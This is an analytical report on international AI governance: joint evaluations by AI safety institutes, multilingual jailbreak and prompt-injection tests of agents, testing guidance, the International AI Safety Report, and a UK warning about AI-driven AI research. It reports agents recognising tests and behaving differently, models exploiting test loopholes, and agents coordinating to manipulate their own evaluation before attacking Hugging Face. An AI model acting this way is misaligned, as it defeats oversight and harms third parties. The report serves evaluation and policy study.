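| The task counts as solved if | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| the only attempt succeeds | 0.3 | 30% |
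| at least one of five attempts succeeds | 1 − 0.7⁵ | 83% |
| at least three of five attempts succeed | 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ | 16% |
| all five attempts succeed | 0.3⁵ | 0.2% |

The second rule is called pass@5. It suits a test of hacking skills, because an attacker can usually try again. A hospital that needs the right answer every time would care more about the last rule. All four figures describe the same model, so other institutes learn very little from a published "83%" if the rule isn't published with it.

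Institutes also can't reliably convert one kind of score into another afterwards. A second model might solve half the tasks 60% of the time and never solve the rest. It would also average 30% with one attempt, but only about 49% with five, because extra attempts don't help with tasks it can't do. To compare the two models, institutes need the results for each task, not just the average.

Results can also differ by chance. If a model's true success rate is 50% and the test has 100 items, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of results will fall within 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 10 points, of the true rate. One institute could report 42% and another 57% even if both ran the test correctly. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, which is a lot of work when each item is a long task that humans have to check.

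### Ten languages

The Americans also ran the pilot's model on a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. For the second exercise, the other nine members asked whether models' safeguards also weaken outside English. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work. The members presented it in Paris during the week of the 2025 summit, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

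*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language then made their own assessment, which was final.

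On average, one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points. They were weakest against jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these. On privacy, surprisingly, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

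The AI judge was unreliable in some languages. It disagreed with the human assessors on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, it accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of another person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations but explained that the hair needed its root. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, while the human assessor thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

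Human assessors also had difficulties. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but assessed the responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so under Canadian law. Vij and colleagues therefore recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, though this makes it harder to claim that every language got the same test.

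The report is less useful to anyone choosing a model, because Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not reveal which scores belong to which. In Kiswahili the models differed by up to 31 points in some categories, and a Kenyan ministry would want to know which one scored higher before buying either.

Kenya's role has also drawn criticism. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan experts assessed the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis, but they did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test, and no record shows that they had a right to. The label is harsh, since most other partners also worked on results from Singapore and all of them could discuss the definitions of harm. But Japan and Australia ran their own tests and could check Singapore's results, while Kenya could not.

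### Agents

The same nine members tested AI agents in 2025, in the Network's largest exercise so far. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the half on cyber-attacks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

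Singapore's half had three kinds of task. Some asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests that a careless agent could get wrong, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. Kenya had a larger role this time and wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The Hindi translators replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa in those tasks with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise.

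The agents behaved acceptably much less often than the chat models had. One agent passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the other passed 23%. The highest pass rate in any language was 57%. The best results in the earlier exercise had reached about 99%, though with different models and tasks.

These pass rates reflect both safety and competence. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English failed in execution. Incompetence could also raise a score. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that looked only at the pass rate might conclude that Farsi speakers were better protected.

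Some agents also seemed to realise that they were being tested. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as a simulation and advising responsible use. It may therefore behave differently with a real application form. The AI judges were also less reliable than before. According to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the two judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time and were too lenient in most languages.

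For the cyber half, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 professional-level hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The United States did not take part, but the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge. On the easier set, one model solved 39 of the 79 challenges on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45, so with a single attempt, luck would have decided the result for about half of that set.

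The testers then changed one setting at a time. They doubled the amount of text a model could read and write during an attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), but this hardly helped. One model often used up its tokens repeating a plan that had already failed, while the other tended to give up early. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five.

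The testers' own mistakes caused some of the models' failures. One challenge told the models to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which ruined four of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. More capable models might have worked around many of these faults, but such faults can still make a model look less dangerous than it is.

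The report on the exercise is inconsistent about which model was affected by temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the statistical analysis, Model E did worse when testers raised the temperature, and Model F was largely unaffected. The key findings reverse the two models, and the British summary repeats the reversal. Readers without access to the detailed results could not notice the discrepancy.

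### "Safety" leaves the name

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) quote a draft document they saw that called the change a "re-focus", but neither explanation makes clear why the members removed the word "safety".

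The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names before the Network did. The American account of the Network also gives some support to a political explanation for the change. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network, although CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute. It adds that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with those aims would find it easier to stay in a network for measurement than in one for safety.

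The Network's language changed along with its name. In 2024, its founders wrote of minimising harm and of "potential global risks". The British announcement of December 2025 links testing to public trust, and trust to the adoption of AI, new jobs and business growth. It does not mention risk, and uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name.

But the new name also describes the Network's work more accurately than the old one, which implied more than the members had delivered. As early as the pilot, the institutes said they were studying methods, not trying to produce "safety-oriented results". No joint exercise had led the members to call a model unsafe or ask a company to change one.

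### The best practice document

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several match lessons from the exercises. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and should check for faults, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures.

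The members turned these points into detailed advice in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is mainly for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI models built by others. It covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers.

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and what they want to measure. "Good at science" is too vague to test, but "able to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough. They can then look for a benchmark that fits. They should read some of its questions, check that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model might have seen the answers in training. A human score on the same questions helps evaluators judge whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive.

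Evaluators should always mark answers in the same way so that results are comparable. The right instructions and settings, however, depend on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to find out how much a model can do, identical instructions may be unfair to a model that responds better to different ones. The three SQuAD scores in the pilot would be legitimate under this advice, provided each institute explained what it was trying to measure.

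Capability elicitation means finding instructions and settings that bring out a model's abilities. Testers can overdo it by adjusting the instructions until the model does well on one set of questions. To prevent this, the members recommend dividing the questions into three groups. Testers explore with two to five questions, refine their instructions on 70–80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

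Using some of the questions for refinement can conflict with the need for large samples. A benchmark of 100 questions would leave about 25 for the final score, and at a true rate of 50% the margin of error would grow from 10 points to nearly 20. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and note that testers with a very large set can use a smaller share for refinement. Testers with a small set have to accept a biased score or an imprecise one, or find more questions.

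Evaluators should also keep full logs, including every question and answer, the exact model version, the company that hosted it, the settings and the code version. The host matters because two companies can offer the same model with different limits or in a compressed form. Before a full run, testers should try a few questions and compare the results with published scores. They should read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or noticed it was being tested, and have people check a sample of the scores given by any AI judge.

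To prevent cheating, the members also recommend switching off internet access unless the test needs it. The British institute, which led the Network's work on the guidance, adopted the same rule for its own cyber tests only after the incident with Claude Mythos 5.

Much of the advice comes from an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI wrote and released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary and has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked for comments by 31 March. The Network's document follows the first two parts, adds more on elicitation, and has no equivalent of the third. In July it still cited NIST AI 800-2 as a draft.

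The United States had a large influence on the common method despite missing two of the three exercises, because it had written a detailed text early and the other members found it easier to build on that than to start again. Outsiders could also comment. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents argued that accuracy is not a sufficient goal for an evaluation. A model that solves a task three times in ten may score well on pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and still be useless to someone who depends on it.

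The guidance leaves out most of the tests that governments care about most. It does not cover attempts to defeat safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, or experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous things, and it does not cover agents in depth. The members had good reason to begin with the simplest kind of test, because new evaluators are likely to run it first. They plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

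In February the members had also listed five questions on which they had not agreed:

- Should every evaluation rest on a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- How much should they publish?
- How flexible should a template for reports be?
- How should they test a complete AI system, and not just the model inside it?

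Some member institutes have since published their own answers. Canada favours as much openness as possible, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. France suggests asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with a quick test. Singapore recommends realistic trials of the whole system. The July guidance still describes the question of priorities as open.

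### Is a common method a norm?

The institutes' testing guidance could become a norm among testers. It contains many statements about what evaluators "should" do, and a scientist who tuned a test on the final questions would expect criticism from colleagues. UK AISI has called for "common tools, shared norms" in capability elicitation. The subject is on the institutes' agenda and in an agreed text, but there is little evidence yet that outside evaluators follow the guidance. The institutes' Network doesn't check whether they do or penalise those who don't. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models adds some pressure because it requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

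A norm for how to test models does not establish when a company should hold one back. The institutes had to settle part of that question in their exercises, because they couldn't mark responses without deciding what was unacceptable. But they disagreed over borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. They also never decided how many unacceptable responses were too many. One model in the language exercise gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time, and the report gives no indication of whether a government should be satisfied with that.

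Agreeing on how to measure AI models before setting limits is reasonable. If governments had set a pass mark of 80 on SQuAD before the pilot, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore, and each government could have blamed the others' tests. A limit on dangerous abilities would have the same problem, with more at stake. Developers could also choose the institute whose settings gave the most convenient result.

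But better measurement will not by itself produce an agreed limit. Two governments can accept that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking challenges and still disagree about its release, because one worries more about attacks on hospitals and the other about losing business to China. In 2024 the Network's founders planned to work on shared approaches to interpreting tests, and ministers in Seoul wanted common thresholds for severe risk, but the 2026 guidance explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. That omission probably made agreement easier, since a government can accept the guidance without committing to stop anything.

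## How do scientific reports and warnings reach governments' agendas?

Scientists most easily reach a government's agenda when the government has asked for their findings or already employs them. Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, and a version has come out shortly before each later summit, though the Paris and New Delhi declarations show little trace of it. In November 2026, the directors of the UK AI Security Institute, who work for the government, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI that develops AI, and he repeated their warning to Parliament the next day. But Burnham had been seeking an international agreement on AI since September, so he cannot have got the idea from their letter.

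### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Two short updates followed that autumn, the second of which covered technical safeguards (AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). The latest full edition came out on 3 February 2026, and its publishers expected it to inform discussions in New Delhi later that month (AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026)).

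More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person to its Expert Advisory Panel. Australia, for example, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The panel advises, but the experts have full discretion over the content, so a government can choose its representative but cannot remove text it dislikes. A government can also withhold its support. According to *Time*, the United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 edition, which was still published.

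The writers do not vote on disputed questions. They describe the range of expert opinion and point out where evidence is missing. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought the loss of human control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but a minister who reads it learns only that experts disagree. Ministers would also benefit from knowing how many experts hold each view and what evidence would change their minds.

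The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* notes. One good reason is that the science cannot determine which policy to adopt. The 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose needless costs, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The choice depends on how much risk a country will accept and who would bear the costs. Leaving out recommendations also helps diplomatically, because governments that disagree about regulation can all nominate someone to a panel that will not tell them to regulate. The drawback is that a government can accept every finding in the report and do nothing about it.

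### What changed between the two editions

Both full editions divide the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The second covers fewer of the wider effects, dropping the first's separate treatment of market concentration, copyright and the environment. It concentrates on risks that emerge as the best models improve, and covers AI agents in more detail. Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published*, a law firm's summary, identifies better performance and heavy investment in agents as the main developments in the year between the two editions.

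The evidence on biological weapons became more worrying. In the first edition, it came largely from written tests, including one in which assessors preferred a model's plans to those of experts with doctorates. By the second edition, several developers had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

The first edition described models that could handle cyber-attack tasks of low or medium difficulty. The second cited a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Both attackers and defenders can use that skill, and the report left open which side would gain more.

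The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This change matters most to the safety institutes because it affects testing itself. Some agents in the Network's joint exercise also seemed to recognise that they were being tested.

None of this reached the New Delhi declaration, partly because of timing. The second edition appeared a week before negotiators had a nearly final text. The first came out on 29 January 2025, and EU governments began voting on the Paris statement a week later. Publishing so late brings press coverage but leaves little chance to influence the summit's text. Members of the advisory panel see earlier drafts of the report and could have alerted their governments, so timing is not the only reason. The French and Indian hosts had also chosen other priorities.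 An edition published six months before a summit, while the host was still choosing its themes, would have a better chance.

### The UN's panel and the climate precedent

The report now has a counterpart at the United Nations, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
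| Mandate | Governments at Bletchley requested it; it covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | A General Assembly resolution; it covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Membership | More than 100 contributors under one chair; governments nominate an advisory panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years, at most two from any country |
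| Timing | Shortly before each summit, with short updates in between | A summary every year, for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI |
| State control | Governments nominate advisers; the writers decide the content | The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them; the members decide the content |

The UN panel has the broader mandate and can claim to work for every member state, including the many not invited to Bletchley. But states have more say over who sits on it, which brought politics into the appointments. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Bengio's report needs no such vote, but it depends on governments for funding and on summit hosts, who decide how prominently to feature it. The organisers in Paris gave it little prominence.

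Neither body gives governments the power they have over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write the IPCC's long assessments, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, though governments can still remove material. In Berlin in 2014, they removed from a summary the figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, but the figures stayed in the full report.

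Line-by-line approval is slow, and a single objector can weaken a sentence. But a government that has approved a sentence in front of all the others finds it awkward to dispute that sentence later. The AI reports lack this advantage, so India could nominate an adviser to the International AI Safety Report and, in the same month, publish a declaration that ignored the report without contradicting anything India had agreed to. Approving a whole AI report line by line would work badly, because a long negotiation could leave the findings a model generation out of date. Governments could instead approve a single page of findings before each summit, which would take less time and still put their agreement on record.

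### The letter of 29 November 2026

The British institute sits inside a government department, so it can raise concerns with the government without waiting for a summit. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote about the use of AI to build AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more of the AI research, which in turn produces more capable AI. If this process needed no people, it would be recursive self-improvement.

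De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They said that companies are handing a growing share of AI research to AI and that people are losing the ability to supervise it. They concluded from this that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but added that they remained highly uncertain.

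The fullest accounts of their evidence are *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) and a German blog post, *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026). The last column of the table shows where each figure comes from.

| Finding | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers delegate more work | Each directs nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day early in 2026 | OpenAI |
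| AI leads more of Anthropic's research and development | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Models are improving faster | About twice the earlier rate | METR, from company data |
| People read few of the records that an automated monitor flags | About 50 of 100,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra suspects that it is in a test | 85% of runs | The institute |
| GPT-6.2 Astra misses known violations when it checks another model | 19%, or 51% when it also sees that model's reasoning | The institute |

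The last figure is the most surprising because more information made the checker worse. Perhaps the other model's reasoning contained excuses that GPT-6.2 Astra treated as valid. This is a problem for companies that plan to use AI to supervise AI. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on its internal platform, far too many for its staff to watch.

The directors could also cite a real failure. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

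They also point out that companies use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester sees them. If the main danger comes from a model that helps to build its successor, a test in the weeks before the public launch comes too late. Britain spent the autumn trying to regain access for pre-launch tests, which, by its own institute's account, miss an important part of the problem.

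### How strong is the evidence?

The figures on automation come mostly from the companies, and they measure different things. OpenAI counts the hours its agents work, some of which are surely wasted. Its agents finish nearly half of several-hour research tasks without help, but fail or need help on the rest. Faisal reports that OpenAI also valued its agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. This measures cost, and an expensive agent may still contribute little. Anthropic's 26% depends on what it means for AI to "lead" a piece of work.

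METR's estimate is more independent, but it rests on data that Anthropic supplied. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee in a letter that METR had found Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI, with substantial uncertainty. AI does best on well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer problems may be slower.

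Anthropic removed parts of METR's report before publication because they could help competitors. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, and asked for the full report in confidence within a week. The request is reasonable, because a parliament cannot judge a warning based on the speed of a company's research if it has to take the company's word for that speed.

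The institute's own measurements are harder to dismiss, because it has less reason than a company to make AI look powerful. It found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete without help was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time was under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Skill at hacking is only indirect evidence about skill at AI research, though both require a model to work through long technical problems.

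The evidence supports the claim that AI does much more AI research than it did a year ago, but it does not establish that people will soon no longer be involved. According to the institute's primer, people still set research priorities and judge the results, and progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### Did the letter change the prime minister's mind?

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He called for an international agreement on four guardrails, which he wants the G20 to adopt as a "Manchester Compact". He also announced a cabinet committee on AI. This response came one day after the experts' warning, so it looks like a clear case of experts setting an agenda.

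The speed of the government's response is a reason to doubt that the letter prompted it, since governments seldom settle a diplomatic plan, a new committee and a press release in a day. The Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) at 3.14 p.m., and the AI Security Institute (2026) published its four-page letter ten minutes later, at Burnham's request. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated.

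Burnham had already told reporters in September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly, that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global deal on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported the same ambition a day later. Burnham set out the plan again in mid-November, about two weeks before the letter.

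Other pressures had built up. In a letter published by UK Parliament, MPs asked the AI minister on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic researcher was among those warning of catastrophe, and Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In the last week of November, a cyber-attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said the evidence suggested that AI had assisted it. Because the department pays pensions, the attack was easier to explain to voters than a feedback loop in a laboratory.

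The institute had given similar warnings before without this result. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer quoted its view that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). The minister replied that existing regulators would take the institute's findings into account.

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, helps explain the difference. Kingdon argues that an issue rises when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, somebody has a policy ready, and the politics are favourable. Advocates often wait years for such a moment. By November 2026, Britain had a recent attack, a plan for the G20 and a prime minister who had been in office only since July and was looking for a leading role abroad. The institute already had much of the same argument in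 January, when few of those conditions were in place.

The institute may still have had influence even though the plan came first, because its staff can advise ministers long before they publish anything. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also AI adviser to the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, according to the government release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In September, Burnham said that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him think again, and cited the institute's expertise as a reason Britain could be an "honest broker". He may have heard the letter's points in private before it was published.

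The letter's most plausible effect was to change the argument for the plan. In September Burnham promised a middle way between the benefits and dangers of AI and did not want to be a "doom-monger". In November he still said it was not "all doom", but he now based his case on a specific danger, recursive self-improvement, and had a government body's figures to support it. He read MPs the directors' conclusion, including the words about their uncertainty, which his office's press release left out.

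This influence depends on access, which the institute does not give equally. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for an answer. If the institute advises the prime minister more readily than Parliament, it can put a subject on the government's agenda before the MPs who should examine its evidence have had a meeting.

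### Do experts favour the risks they study?

A sceptic could say that all these warnings come from people who would be expected to give them. The British institute recruits specialists in dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and those are the dangers it finds. The government chose Bengio to lead the international report months after he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The experts' organisations also gain when ministers are worried. The November Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the institute is the obvious body to do the testing. On this view, governments hear more about self-improving AI than about discrimination or surveillance because they employ people to study the first and not the other two.

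In the experts' defence, people often study a danger because they already have grounds to think it serious. A volcanologist's choice of field doesn't make her warning of an eruption wrong. Experts' warnings should be judged by whether others can check the evidence and whether the experts also publish findings that weaken their case. Both bodies have done so. The 2026 edition of the international report recorded that early studies had found no clear effect of AI on overall employment, and the institute's primer discusses the possibility that progress will slow. Governments also nominate the report's advisers, which makes it harder for one school of thought to control the text.

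This defence works better for an institute's findings than for its choice of subjects. An institute can be right about everything it measures and still mislead a government about which harms matter most, because nobody has measured the others. When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in 2025, he told it not to work on bias or freedom of speech, so it will never write to the prime minister about either. More balanced scientists could not have corrected this, because the decision was the minister's. A government that wants to know about other harms has to pay other experts to study them and give those experts the same access to the prime minister.

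## How do governments use these platforms to claim leadership?

Governments claim leadership in AI by hosting meetings, drafting texts for others to sign and offering help that other countries want. Hosting and drafting require little sacrifice. It is harder to find a case where other countries changed their conduct in response, or where the government claiming to lead accepted a burdensome rule itself. The competition for leadership has now moved to the G20, whose members are 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. In September 2026, G20 ministers agreed on an American-led text that leaves technology policy to each country. Britain takes over the presidency in December and wants the same governments to accept common guardrails for AI.

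### A test for leadership claims

Four questions help to judge a government's claim:

1. Did it act before others did?
2. Did it write the text?
3. Did others follow?
4. Did it bind itself?

A government's claim to leadership depends most on whether other governments followed it. Another government's signature is weak evidence of this unless that government then does something it would not have done anyway. Accepting a binding rule at home also supports the claim. The government may lose money, votes or business by doing so, which gives other governments more reason to believe that it means what it says.

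Gordon Brown's record in the financial crisis is an example of successful international leadership. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the willing' for AI", 2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, Brown was the last British prime minister to chair the G20, and Burnham hopes to copy his approach. In October 2008 Brown's government used public money to buy shares in British banks, and the eurozone and the United States announced similar rescues within a week. At the London summit the following April, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial rules. Britain and other members later wrote tougher capital requirements for banks into their own law.

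None of the claims about AI does as well on all four questions.

| Claimant | What it offers | Acted first? | Wrote a text? | Did others follow? | Bound itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Technical authority, honest broker | First summit and institute | Bletchley Declaration; now preparing the Manchester Compact | Yes, on summits and institutes | No AI law |
| United States | Innovation, sovereignty, light rules | Announced its institute in the same month as Britain | Chaired the meeting that agreed the Carolina Principles | The G20 agreed, but to very little | No |
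| China | Technology and a voice for developing countries | First to propose a world AI organisation | Action plan and founding agreement | 37 other founding members | First to ratify |
| India | A voice for developing countries | First developing country to host a summit | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries endorsed a text without duties | No |
| France | A route between American and Chinese AI | First host to put energy on the agenda | Paris Statement | India kept the wider agenda | No |
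| European Union | Binding law | First comprehensive AI law | AI Act | Partly | Yes |
| Switzerland | Neutral ground | No | Geneva text still to come | Too early | Too early |

### China builds an organisation

China argues that developing countries should share in both AI technology and the decisions about it. President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai, where China also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to Fudan University, more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended. The non-binding plan has 13 points, on subjects such as digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and safety.

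The organisation has moved quickly since then. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with the UN Secretary-General present (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more soon joined. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The organisation was still not fully operational.

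The fullest description of WAICO comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. According to SESEC, a council will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. WAICO's three priorities are to help countries build up their skills and research, to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work. It is nevertheless independent of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026).

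The members listed in August come mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, so with China the organisation has five of the G20's 19 countries. It has no G7 members. Kenya, a founding member, also belongs to the Network alongside Britain and the United States, so joining does not have to mean choosing a side. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone has about a sixth of the world's people.

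Most of these countries have limited AI capabilities, and SESEC asks whether they will have a real say or end up adopting Chinese standards. It compares the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The comparison suggests how standards could spread without a vote. A ministry whose staff trained on Chinese systems will probably buy more of them and then find it convenient to write its procurement rules around them.

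That is a reason to watch the organisation, but also a reason countries join it. The New Delhi charter on access to AI contained no firm commitments to developing countries, and Western safety institutes offer them testing methods. A country with few data centres and engineers may reasonably prefer an organisation that promises training and equipment.

China does reasonably well on the test so far. It proposed the body, largely set the terms and found 37 partners. It has also regulated generative AI at home since August 2023, earlier than most countries. But China sacrifices little by ratifying an agreement that brings a headquarters to Shanghai, and none of the three priorities would limit what Chinese developers build. The better measure will be how many of the other founders ratify, and whether the council ever takes a decision that China dislikes.

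### India speaks for developing countries

India makes a similar claim without an organisation. It used the New Delhi summit to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promoted India as a source of affordable technology for a diverse public. The government is paying domestic companies to build models that handle the country's 22 official languages and need little computing power. Many other developing countries could use such models.

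More than 100 countries sent representatives to the summit, but hardly any Chinese participants came because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year. India is not on SESEC's list of members of WAICO, China's organisation. The two largest developing countries therefore each claim to represent the others, and many of those other governments have both endorsed India's declaration and joined WAICO, which they can do without losing anything.

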